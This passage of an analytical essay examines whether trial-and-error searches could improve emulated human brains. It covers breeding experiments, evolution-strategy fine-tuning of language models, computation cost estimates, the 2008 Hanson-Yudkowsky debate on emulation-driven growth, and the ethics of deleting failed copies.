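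Brain size responded quickly to selection. The large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, and by 13.6% in the fourth generation, according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size in visual acuity*. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reports that in the fifth generation they differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. If the large-brained and small-brained lines changed by equal amounts in opposite directions, brain size in the large-brained lines grew by about 2% per generation.

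The benefit to the fish's abilities is less clear. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained ones. Large-brained females had earlier done better in a different learning task. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that this result showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In the serial reversal test, where the rewarded choice keeps switching, brain size did not predict how females went about learning.

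In the original 2013 experiment, the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced about a fifth fewer young in their first brood. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and the usual explanation is that the fish compensated by growing less of something else. An emulation has no gut, so this trade-off would not carry over, though bigger brains would take more computation to run.

A change in temperament is more worrying for emulations. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation* (2014), Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues linked large brains to a more proactive personality, although the breeders had selected only for size. This supports Mennen's concern that a search for better thinking would also change motives.

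Robert Tryon's rat-breeding experiment, which began in California in the 1920s, shows the risk of relying on narrow tests. Tryon ran rats through a maze with 17 choice points, counted their wrong turns, and bred the best with the best and the worst with the worst. After about seven generations, the error counts of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines hardly overlapped, and further selection made little difference. The search worked very well using only the rats' errors in one maze.

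But the bright rats were not brighter in general. When Lloyd Searle gave both lines a wide range of tests in 1949, the dull rats did as well or better on many of them. The bright rats were more interested in food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, and the dull ones seemed afraid of the apparatus. The psychologist Edward Tolman gave rats from both lines the chance to take a shortcut to food, and roughly equal numbers of each took it. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* suggests why skill in one maze need not help in another. A rat could solve Tryon's maze by learning a sequence of left and right turns, or perhaps by following the scent of earlier rats, without forming a map of it. Tryon's breeding had produced rats that were good at his maze, much as chemists' screening produces enzymes that are good at what the screen tests.

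Both experiments show that selection can change what a brain does without anyone understanding the brain. However, the breeders mostly re-sorted gene variants that already existed in the population. Those variants had survived in living animals, so few can have been disastrous. Experimenters who start from one saved state have no such variants and must produce every change themselves. This is a reason to borrow differences that geneticists have already found among people rather than make changes at random.

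### Random changes to trained neural networks

Artificial neural networks are the only one of these systems that experimenters can copy exactly, as they could an emulation. The recent experiments use language models, networks that first learn from a huge collection of writing to predict text. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and it can have billions of them. Engineers usually use gradients to improve a finished model on a task. One common method, GRPO, has the model answer a question several times and then makes its better answers more likely.

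Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, replaced the gradient with random variation. In each round they made 30 variants of a model by adding a small random number to every weight, and scored them on the same questions. They then averaged all 30 random changes, weighting each by how far its variant scored above or below the mean, and moved the original model's weights a short way in the resulting direction. Changes that scored below the mean counted in reverse, so bad variants also helped set the direction. Experimenters could adjust an emulation's synapses in the same way.

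The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models with between half a billion and eight billion weights, the method raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO. One model's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with the method and to 32.5% with GRPO.

Other groups found a smaller advantage or none. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran eight comparisons, and GRPO won seven, usually by less than five points but once by 22. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, obtained these accuracies on four tasks:

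| Task | Starting model | GRPO | Evolution, 100 rounds | Evolution, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

It is surprising that this works at all, because in Fisher's model with billions of dimensions, the average of 30 random changes contains a small useful part and a much larger useless one. Hoy and colleagues found that the useless part builds up like a random walk. The weights moved about 90 to 110 times as far as under GRPO, mostly in directions that hardly affected performance on the task.

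If so, the effective dimension must be far below the number of weights. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of this in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They could undo most of the weight changes, starting with the smallest, without losing much of the gain. Larger models also needed fewer variants. Cutting the number from 64 to 16 lowered the training score by about 7% in a model with half a billion weights, but by only 0.3% in one with three billion. If brains behaved similarly, the number of synapses alone would not make a search hopeless.

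The search can damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Progress on Countdown levelled off after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best, whereas with GRPO it stayed steady. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on their four tasks in turn, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it rose slightly. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

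Ba and colleagues dispute that the method necessarily causes forgetting. They found that other abilities generally stayed intact, and attributed the earlier result to overfitting to a small set of training questions. The amount of forgetting probably depends on how long the training runs and how varied its questions are. This matters for emulations because engineering tests would take so long that experimenters could use only a few, similar tasks.

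Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, searched without repeated rounds. They made up to 5,000 random variants of a model, kept the 50 that scored best on a small set of questions, and decided each new answer by a vote among those 50. With equal training compute, this mostly matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies, though in some comparisons those methods gave a single answer without voting. On some tasks, most random changes raised the score. Helpful changes were more common in larger models, but the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. The method failed on networks that had not first learned from text, and the gains levelled off as the number of variants grew.

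Much of this gain did not require a better network. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the results, then made each variant by adding a fixed random bias to the model's preferences among output words instead of changing its weights. On a set of mathematics problems, selecting among these variants and taking a vote raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while changing the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of variants. Taking the most common of 50 randomly sampled answers from the unchanged model gave 77.7%.

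A search on emulations would need the same control. If 50 variants solve a problem together, experimenters should check whether 50 baseline copies, run with different random numbers, could do it too. Otherwise they may credit a change to the brain for a result that a group of unchanged copies could have achieved.

### New ability or old

A search can raise a model's score without creating a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at what it could already do from training that extends what it can do. One way to tell them apart is to give the original model many attempts at a problem. If it sometimes succeeds, a variant that always succeeds is more reliable but has no new ability.

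By this measure, the searches mostly brought out abilities the models already had. Ba and colleagues trained a three-billion-weight model on school mathematics, and its success rate on a single attempt rose from 77.7% to 81.6%. But its chance of at least one success in 32 attempts fell from 98.1% to 97.9%. That test had almost no room for improvement, but averaged over several tasks, success within 32 attempts still rose by only 0.1 to 1.8 points in the four models they trained. In Gan and Isola's result on similar problems, correcting the format of the answer contributed 19.0 points of the gain, more than the 12.3 points from correcting the answer itself.

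The best evidence that the search can produce new abilities comes from the method's developers. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with gradient training on three sets of mathematics problems, using many attempts at each problem. The model trained with evolution strategies solved 84 problems that the starting model had failed, and failed 24 that the starting model had solved. For a gradient-trained version of the same model, the figures were 52 and 106. So the search did more than preserve the starting model's abilities, though the starting model might have solved some of the 84 with a few hundred more attempts.

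An employer may value reliability as much as novelty. An emulated engineer who has one excellent idea a year would be far more valuable if they had one a week. A search that only brought out existing ability could therefore be very profitable, but the improvement would stop at roughly the best that the person could already do on a lucky day. These experiments give little support to Mennen's intelligence explosion, which would require going beyond that limit.

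### Cost, useful changes and side effects

| Search | One test | Share of changes that worked | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach circuit | A short simulation | 2.2% matched living animals | Hidden differences that appear under disturbance |
| Enzymes | A small laboratory reaction | One confirmed improvement among 522 variants in one library | Proteins that misfold |
| Guppies and rats | Part of an animal's life | Not measured, since breeders re-sorted existing genes | Smaller guts, fewer young, altered temperament |
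| Language models | Answers to a few hundred questions | Most, on some tasks | Losses of a few points on other tests |

Most of these searches were possible because each test was quick and easy to run. Hoy and colleagues' shorter runs took 100 rounds of 30 variants, or 3,000 tests. If each test were a month of engineering work, the same schedule would take 250 copy-years and more than eight subjective years from start to finish. With year-long tests, it would take 3,000 copy-years and 100 subjective years. A test also has to measure the trait the search is meant to improve. A chemist can test an enzyme directly on the reaction it is meant to speed up. Tryon used a maze as a stand-in for intelligence, and his rats got better mainly at the maze.

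The share of useful changes varied enormously, and the share for a brain could fall almost anywhere in that range. Like a language model, an adult brain has learned a great variety of things, so small changes might often bring out one of its abilities. But many of the models started with low or erratic scores, and some lost marks merely for writing the answer in the wrong place. An employer would choose to emulate an engineer who already works well and reliably, so helpful changes would probably be much rarer.

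Researchers found side effects where they looked for them. Kotrschal and colleagues knew about the guppies' smaller guts because they had measured guts as well as brains. Some losses were too small to notice at first. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the general-knowledge score fell by only half a point after the first task, no more than under GRPO, but by 3.7 points after the fourth.

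## Counting the computation

To test an emulation, experimenters have to run a whole brain for as long as the test lasts. The computation that a search uses is therefore the product of five numbers:

total = F × T × V × k × R.

F is the number of FLOP needed for one second of subjective time, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. T is the subjective length of a test in seconds, V the number of variants in a round, k the number of tests per variant and R the number of rounds. Baseline copies need extra computation, but a hundred of them would add only 2.5% to a round of 4,000 tests.

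Running the copies faster finishes the search sooner without changing this total. At Hanson's 260 times human speed, a copy completes a one-week test in 39 minutes. It needs far more hardware to perform 260 times as many operations per second, but the total number of operations in the test is the same as at ordinary speed.

They can choose four of the five numbers. The other one, F, depends on how much of a brain's detail matters, which nobody knows.

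### One second of a human brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation that estimated F at several levels of detail. They put F at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second if each neuron can be a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and at 10²² if the emulation has to follow the electrical state of each compartment, or short stretch of a nerve cell. Their estimates ranged from 10¹⁵, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10⁴³, for one that tracks single molecules.

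The two middle figures don't quite follow from the entries beside them. For spiking neurons, the roadmap lists 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps per second, which gives 10¹⁹. For the detailed model, it lists 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, but the total counts them ten times per millisecond. Counting them once gives 10²¹. An appendix gives a third figure, 1.2 × 10¹⁸, for a brain of detailed compartments. This also seems to be a mistake, because it counts operations per millisecond as operations per second. The corrected value is 1.2 × 10²¹. Sandberg and Bostrom claimed only rough orders of magnitude, and 10¹⁸ and 10²² still work as outer bounds for the two kinds of model.

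More recently, Zanichelli and colleagues called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", for the same reason as in 2008. They estimated the hardware needed for two human-scale models, one with very simple neurons and one with five compartments per neuron, and concluded that either would need a large cluster of chips, but no larger than the biggest that now exist. Neither model includes long-term changes in synapses, so neither could form a new memory. A search for better engineers would also need computation for learning.

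*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, adds learning to the five-compartment model. Its rough calculations, made with help from the AI model Claude, start from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, 98% of it for synapses. Most of that computation is wasted, because a conventional simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, while cortical neurons fire between one and five times a second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, which in theory reduces the computation several hundredfold. The memo allows for a 10- to 50-fold reduction in practice. Less precise arithmetic halves the remaining computation, and learning doubles it.

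| Estimate | Model | FLOP per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2008 | Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2008 | Detailed electrophysiology | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
| Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026 | Simplest neurons | about 10¹⁹ | 1–3 petabytes |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, 2026 | Five compartments, every synapse updated at every step | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | not given |
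| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, 2026 | The same, event-driven and able to learn | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 3–5 petabytes |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The last row is close to the 2008 figure for much simpler neurons, but only because of the event-driven method. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that this method saves less in densely connected networks with a lot of firing. Detailed neuron models are also hard to run with it because their voltages change continuously.

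### Memory and communication

Chips may run out of memory before arithmetic capacity. A computer has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory, even the inactive ones. Nvidia's H100 chip, the standard reference for AI hardware, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill between 37,500 and 62,500 of them. The memo's central figure of 20,000 chips per emulation presumably relies on compressing the state. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, also arrives at 20,000 for the simplest neurons. Twenty thousand is a reasonable figure for planning, but it could easily be two or three times too low.

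Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would also require moving about 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) of data each second, as much as eight million H100s can read from their memory. Event-driven simulation greatly reduces this traffic, but signals must still travel between chips. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, with about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, mainly because the processors had to wait for messages from one another. At that speed, a one-week test would take more than two years.

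These delays also limit how fast an emulation can run. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At 100 times human speed, each step must finish within a microsecond, about the time a message takes to cross the network and return. The memo puts the practical limit on present hardware at about five times human speed, so Hanson's fast uploads would need a different kind of machine. At five times human speed, fifty rounds of one-year tests would take ten years, rather than the ten weeks they would take at 260 times human speed.

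Up to that limit, however, running faster saves money. If an emulation occupies 20,000 chips because it needs their memory, much of their arithmetic capacity is idle at human speed. Running five times faster uses that capacity, so each week of testing takes up the chips for a fifth of the time, which lowers the rent even though the number of operations is the same.

### The bill for the worked search

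The example search had 20 rounds of 1,000 variants with four tests each, or 80,000 tests. If each test lasts a week, the copies live through a total of 80,000 weeks, or about 1,500 years. At 604,800 seconds a week, this takes 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP using the lower of the two 2008 estimates and 4.8 × 10³² using the higher.

For comparison, training the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run that the research group Epoch AI had on record in July 2026. At the lower estimate, that much computation would run one emulation for 16 years, enough for about 1% of the search.

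The comparison makes emulation look better than it should, because AI companies train their models on special chip circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers. According to the memo, brain simulations can't use those circuits, so an H100 can run them at only about 67 trillion operations per second, roughly a fifteenth of its peak for AI.

The world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). There is no later count, but we can guess from growth rates. The stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so about 10 million of the 15 million were added that year. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 2026 would add another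 25 million, bringing the total to around 40 million.

| | At 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | At 10²² FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Whole search | 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.8 × 10³² FLOP |
| Compared with training Grok 4 | about 100 times | about a million times |
| Time on 40 million H100-equivalents | 7 months | 5,700 years |

Counting memory instead of arithmetic gives a similar answer for the less demanding model. At 20,000 chips per emulation, forty million chips could hold 2,000 emulations. Together they would live 1,500 years in about nine months at human speed. A single company would take much longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Google DeepMind's computing capacity at between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the company used all of it, the search would take 12 to 31 years at human speed, or 2.5 to 6 years at five times that speed.

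At the memo's price of $2 per chip per hour, an emulation costs $40,000 an hour and the search costs about $540 billion. Running the emulations at five times human speed would cut the cost of the search to about $110 billion.

The search could also need far more tests than this. If each round gains a tenth less than the one before, keeping the reliability constant over 20 rounds takes 14 times as many tests as the original plan, with nearly half of them in the last three rounds. Together, the copies would live almost 22,000 years for a total gain of 25 points. Some of the most valuable abilities require one-year tests, which would multiply the original plan's computation by 52.

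But nobody will pay these prices with 2026 hardware, because no human brain can be emulated yet. Schons tentatively gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, and expects it to be of a generic brain rather than a particular person's. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching about 700,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. If it kept doubling at that pace, one site could run all 4,000 tests of a round at once by about 2030. Trends that steep seldom last, but much slower improvement would be enough. At the slow end of the range that Sandberg and Bostrom thought likely, processing per dollar improves tenfold every 8.7 years, which would cut $540 billion to about $2.7 billion in twenty years.

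Memory and the connections between chips may limit this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has improved threefold, memory speed 1.6-fold and connection speed 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. If the detailed model is necessary, the search might still be out of reach even after those twenty years.

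### Spending less

The easiest way to reduce the computation is to screen out obviously broken variants, such as copies that can't speak or recognise their own names, before giving them a week of engineering problems. Checking 1,000 variants for ten minutes each takes about one copy-week. If as large a share of variants failed as in the enzyme library, this check would cut the round's computation by more than half. It would miss damage that takes longer to appear.

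Experimenters can apply the same idea to the survivors. In a method called successive halving, they test every variant briefly, drop the worse half, test the rest for longer and repeat. Suppose they start with eight variants:

1. Test all eight for one week and keep the best four.
2. Test those four for two more weeks and keep the best two.
3. Test those two for four more weeks and keep the better one.

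Each stage takes 8 copy-weeks, for a total of 24. The two finalists have each had seven weeks of testing. Testing all eight variants for that long would have taken 56 copy-weeks.

In the worked search, the experimenters could drop 500 of the 1,000 variants after the first week and another 250 after the second, then run the remaining 250 for the full four weeks. This takes 2,000 copy-weeks per round instead of 4,000. If early scores differ from later ones only by luck, the chance of discarding the variant that would have won is less than 1%. Keeping only a quarter of the variants each time would reduce the total to about 1,400 copy-weeks and raise that chance to about 5%, though the runner-up is usually almost as good.

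Cutting variants earlier is riskier. After one week, the truly best variant of 1,000 has about a 3% chance of scoring in the bottom half. After one day, the chance is 24%, if luck averages out over time in the usual way.

A bigger worry than luck is that some changes may take a long time to improve performance. A copy whose synapses adapt more quickly might be confused for a week but excellent after six months. Successive halving would remove such copies in every round, so the search would favour copies that do well early. Experimenters could guard against this by testing a few randomly chosen rejects for the full time. If the rejects often did well, the first test would be too short.

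Another way to reduce the computation is to simulate only part of the brain. The computation a simulation needs depends mostly on its number of synapses, so testing a piece of the visual system with 1% of the brain's synapses takes about 1% as much. The experimenters could feed it signals recorded from the whole emulation and see whether a change helps it pick out a faint shape. Gradients also work best on short, well-defined tasks like this one. But the recorded signals wouldn't change in response to the piece's altered output, whereas other regions in the whole brain would respond to it and might cancel the improvement or come to depend on it. Motivation, fatigue and judgement involve so much of the brain that the experimenters couldn't study them in any one piece.

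Emulating animals would take even less computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse brain has 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain, so emulating a mouse for a thousand weeks would take about as much computation as emulating a human for one. Tests on emulated mice could show whether a change causes seizures or ruins memory, but not whether it makes a human emulation a better engineer.

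Changing only a few settings reduces the number of tests, but each test still takes as much computation. In Fisher's model, halving the distance to the optimum would take about 34 trials for ten settings. With four one-week tests per trial, this comes to 136 copy-weeks and about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the lower estimate, less than a fifth of what it took to train Grok 4. Four tests would often be too few to detect the small gains near the end, so the actual total would be higher. Ten settings can also produce only a limited range of brains, and one of them might help only when changed together with an eleventh that nobody varied.

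With so few settings, experimenters can also predict scores instead of measuring them all. They fit a statistical model to the variants they have already tested, use it to predict which untested combinations should score highest, test a few of those and refit the model. For ten settings, a model with a straight-line effect and a curve for each setting, plus an interaction for each pair, has 66 numbers to estimate. A few hundred tests might be enough. Ranking all of the nearly ten million combinations of five values per setting would then take almost no computation. For 1,000 settings, the same kind of model has about half a million numbers to estimate. Estimating them would take more tests than the search the model was meant to replace.

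Such a model is least reliable for variants unlike any already tested, including any real breakthrough. The winner's curse also returns, because the highest predicted score for a combination is often an overestimate. Experimenters should use some of their tests on the variants with the most uncertain predictions, even if those variants' predicted scores are low.

### The 2008 debate over cheaper emulations

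Experimenters can also lower F itself by trial and error. They simplify something in a copy's software, check that the copy is still sane and able, and keep the simplification if it is. This is easier to test than better thinking because the experimenters already know the right answer, which is whatever the original would have done. Small errors might still build up over months. According to the memo, slightly wrong rules for how synapses change could alter a person much as long-term drug use does.

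*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly machine intelligence might take off. In one post, Hanson described teams trying many ways to cut corners on an emulation while checking that it stayed sane. He expected savings in computation of several orders of magnitude to come easily at first, but further savings would quickly become hard to find. He expected a few key insights to bring large savings, but most of the gains to come from many small improvements.

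Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without understanding how it worked. He said that a technology that could do this without driving the emulations insane could also make them smarter. Hanson answered that he was comparing with the first emulation, which would probably be far more detailed than necessary. The 2008 estimates support him. If the first emulation used 10²² FLOP per second and 10¹⁸ was enough, removing the unnecessary detail would cut the computation by a factor of 10,000. Yudkowsky's inference looks too strong, because finding out which details a brain can do without is much easier than finding a better brain.

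Shulman replied to Hanson's post on the same day. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer earns, he argued, the project can put emulations to work on making emulations cheaper. Each saving then lets the same hardware run more researchers, who look for the next one. He defined three quantities. The stock of research, s, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulation. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

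ds/dt = h × e,

where e depends on s, because past research is what made emulations cheaper.

The growth of efficiency depends on how e rises with s. If e rises in proportion to s, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. A project that doubled its efficiency every year would double it every five weeks with ten times the hardware. If e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If e rises with the square of s, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, and efficiency in theory becomes infinite at a definite date. Shulman argued that steady growth requires a very particular relation between research and efficiency. Progress would be very slow with much less hardware and explosive with ten times more. He expected a leading project to seek enough hardware for explosive growth, perhaps by having a government hand over much of a nation's server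 capacity.

Efficiency can't rise indefinitely, because any emulation needs some computation. The memo cites Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for doing a brain's cognitive work by any method. On that estimate, an emulation that starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second could become up to a thousand times more efficient, but a program that used so little computation might no longer work as the brain does, and then it wouldn't be an emulation. The memory needed for each synapse also limits efficiency, unless experimenters can remove synapses without harm.

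Hanson replied that a team with a cheaper emulation gains wealth, but that this wealth gives it no special advantage in finding the next saving, because anyone else with money can also invest in research. Yudkowsky objected that the team with the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Hanson answered that using an emulation for research costs the team the income it could have earned by renting it out. James Miller, another contributor, added that a rival with a good prospect of profit could borrow the money it needed. Shulman countered that while only one team knows the cheaper design, its money buys much more research than anyone else's, and that renting out emulations could reveal the design. Hanson expected secrets to leak and thought the leading project was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead.

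Hanson's reply is a good reason to doubt that one team would get far ahead of all the others. But the feedback would continue, because research by many competing teams also makes emulations cheaper. Hanson expected emulations to work on improving emulations and the computer chips they run on, and he expected the whole economy to settle into a faster rate of growth. His stronger argument against an explosion is the earlier one, that the easy savings run out, which amounts to claiming that e rises slowly with s.

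On current estimates, the feedback couldn't begin with today's hardware. An hour of an emulation's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. Human researchers or cheaper chips would first have to cut the cost by a factor of 40 to 200. According to the memo, other AI systems are also likely to do such research more cheaply than emulations could, in which case the savings might come without any emulated researchers.

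Reducing F would help the search less than it would help an employer. If F fell to a tenth of its value, an employer could run ten times as many engineers for the same money. Experimenters who used the saving to test ten times as many variants would gain 3.8 points in the first round instead of 2.9, and a year-long test would still last a subjective year.

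## Whether the failed copies are wronged

The search in the worked example takes 80,000 week-long tests, and an altered copy of the engineer lives through each one. If every round resembles the first, about 84% of the altered copies are worse engineers than the copy they came from, and they live through roughly 67,000 of the weeks. Each round has one winner, and the experimenters delete nearly all the other copies.

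A low score is a poor measure of harm, however. The average change in the example lowers the score by 2 points, a tenth of the standard deviation among engineers, and the worst of 1,000 variants typically loses only 8 or 9 points. Someone could lose that much and still have a good week. The worrying changes are those that a normal distribution leaves out. Shulman expected most alterations to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. If even a tenth of the variants were left that way, they would live 8,000 of the weeks, or about 150 copy-years.

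To wrong someone is to give them a justified complaint, which takes more than leaving them worse off. The argument that the search wrongs its failed copies needs four premises:

1. An emulation of a person is conscious, or may well be.
2. Many changes to an emulated brain cause distress or serious impairment.
3. Each variant is a subject in its own right, so another copy's good week does not make up for its bad one.
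4. Benefits to other people do not entitle experimenters to treat a subject in this way.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make a similar argument using the story of Emma, an imaginary emulation whose developers improve her by trial and error. They list ten ways this might wrong her. Of these, wrongful creation, wrongful destruction and inflicting suffering apply most directly to a search for better engineers.

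Emma has a far worse time than the engineer would. She starts as an average of thousands of brain scans, and her mind needs several million years' worth of processing before it works even as well as a dreaming or psychotic person's. Later, her copies live through about ten billion subjective years of tests. A search that starts from one working brain avoids the incoherent years, and the search in the worked example lasts about 1,500 copy-years in all. But its experimenters would still change a mind without knowing how the changes would feel.

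### Whether an emulation is conscious

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) argues that emulations can be conscious. He imagines someone replacing the neurons in a living brain one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The brain's owner behaves as before, because every part still sends the same signals to its neighbours. Eventually the whole brain is electronic.

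Chalmers concludes that consciousness would most likely stay throughout if a person's neurons were gradually replaced with artificial parts that did the same job, because he finds the alternatives very hard to believe. If consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron, or some small part of one, would make the difference between full experience and none. If it faded, a person halfway through might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red car, with nothing wrong in their reasoning. On this view, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. Although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer is a computer, and Chalmers thinks a simulation can be conscious in the same way that it can compute.

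Biological theorists of consciousness deny this. They hold that only living things can be conscious, however well a machine copies their organisation. They can accept everything Chalmers assumes about behaviour and still say that consciousness fades. Speech depends on the signals, which haven't changed, so the owner would keep describing colours they no longer saw. This position is consistent, but it implies that a person who functions normally could be wrong about almost everything they experience. Chalmers grants that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but adds that the same is true of neurons.

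*Which computations do I care about* makes a similar argument from the first-person perspective. If someone replaced your neurons while you were unconscious, you couldn't tell on waking which kind of neurons you had. This is persuasive only to people who already accept that somebody would wake up, which biological theorists deny.

The replacement argument strictly applies only to baseline copies, because a variant no longer works exactly as the original brain did. But the variant matches another possible brain, one whose receptors are 5% more sensitive. If a living person with that brain would be conscious, as people taking ordinary drugs are, then so is the variant. A variant as badly impaired as someone in a coma might have no experience and so be unable to suffer.

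If emulations are conscious, being software does not weaken their moral claim on us. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and that only psychological and social differences are directly relevant. An emulated engineer has the same psychology as a human engineer.

Expert opinion leans towards the possibility of conscious software. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people early that year, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. The median estimate was a 90% chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience, and respondents judged brain simulations the likeliest type to have it. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably contains too many people who find such minds plausible or important.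 They recommend also consulting a larger survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which AI researchers and members of the American public both gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance that AI systems with subjective experience will exist. That question was about AI systems in general, so it bears less directly on emulations.

If Chalmers is right, nearly all of the emulations are conscious, and if the biological theorists are right, none are. A 90% chance that they are conscious would therefore apply to all of them together, rather than meaning that nine in ten are conscious, and the experimenters would be taking a single large risk with all 80,000 lives.

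Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a rule for acting under this uncertainty. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the rule is to give an emulation the treatment its original would deserve, because it may have all the same mental properties. An emulated mouse would get the protection due to a mouse, and an emulated person that due to a person. Following the rule will waste some time and money if emulations feel nothing, but ignoring it may cause centuries of misery without anyone knowing if they do feel.

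The rule needs an extension for variants, because an altered mind's mental properties may differ from the original's. For example, a change could make a variant feel worse pain than the original ever did. The natural extension is to treat a variant as one would treat a human whose brain had been altered in the same way.

### Suffering, confusion and painless loss

*The Interests of Digital Minds* points out that even if we assume a system can feel, we may not be sure how we ought to treat it. For a changed copy, the answer depends a lot on whether the change made it suffer, confused it or took away an ability without obvious signs.

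Suffering is the most serious harm a failed copy might face. A stronger response to threats might leave a copy in dread all week, and a weaker response to rewards might leave it depressed. *The problem of artificial suffering* summarises the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that consciousness alone is not enough for suffering. The system must also have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. An emulated person starts with such a model, but a drastic change might destroy it. If Metzinger is right, the most damaged copies may suffer less than those intact enough to know that something has gone terribly wrong.

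Confusion can be frightening. Some people with delirium are terrified, though others are drowsy and calm. Bradley and Saad count making Emma confused and impaired as one way of making her suffer. A confused copy may also be unable to explain what is wrong or ask anyone to stop the test.

A copy might painlessly lose a little of its ability to picture how machine parts fit together, and it may never notice. In ordinary life, such a loss matters mainly because of what it prevents over many years, so a copy that lives for a week misses very little. Bradley and Saad treat stunting as a wrong in itself when someone limits a person's abilities for reasons that don't benefit that person. Emma's developers hold her back deliberately, whereas the experimenters hope that each change will help. That difference in intention matters, but less than it might, because the experimenters know that about five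 in six changes will do harm.

The ten-minute check that saves computation could also prevent a great deal of harm. If a tenth of the variants in the search (2,000) are ruined, all of them fail the check, and the experimenters stop them at once, they live for a combined two weeks instead of 150 years.

But the check finds only copies that can't speak or recognise their own names. A depressed or frightened copy would pass. If fear made a copy work harder, it might even get the best score in its round. The experimenters would then build on it, and every later variant would begin with the same fear. The successful copies may therefore need protection as much as the failed ones.

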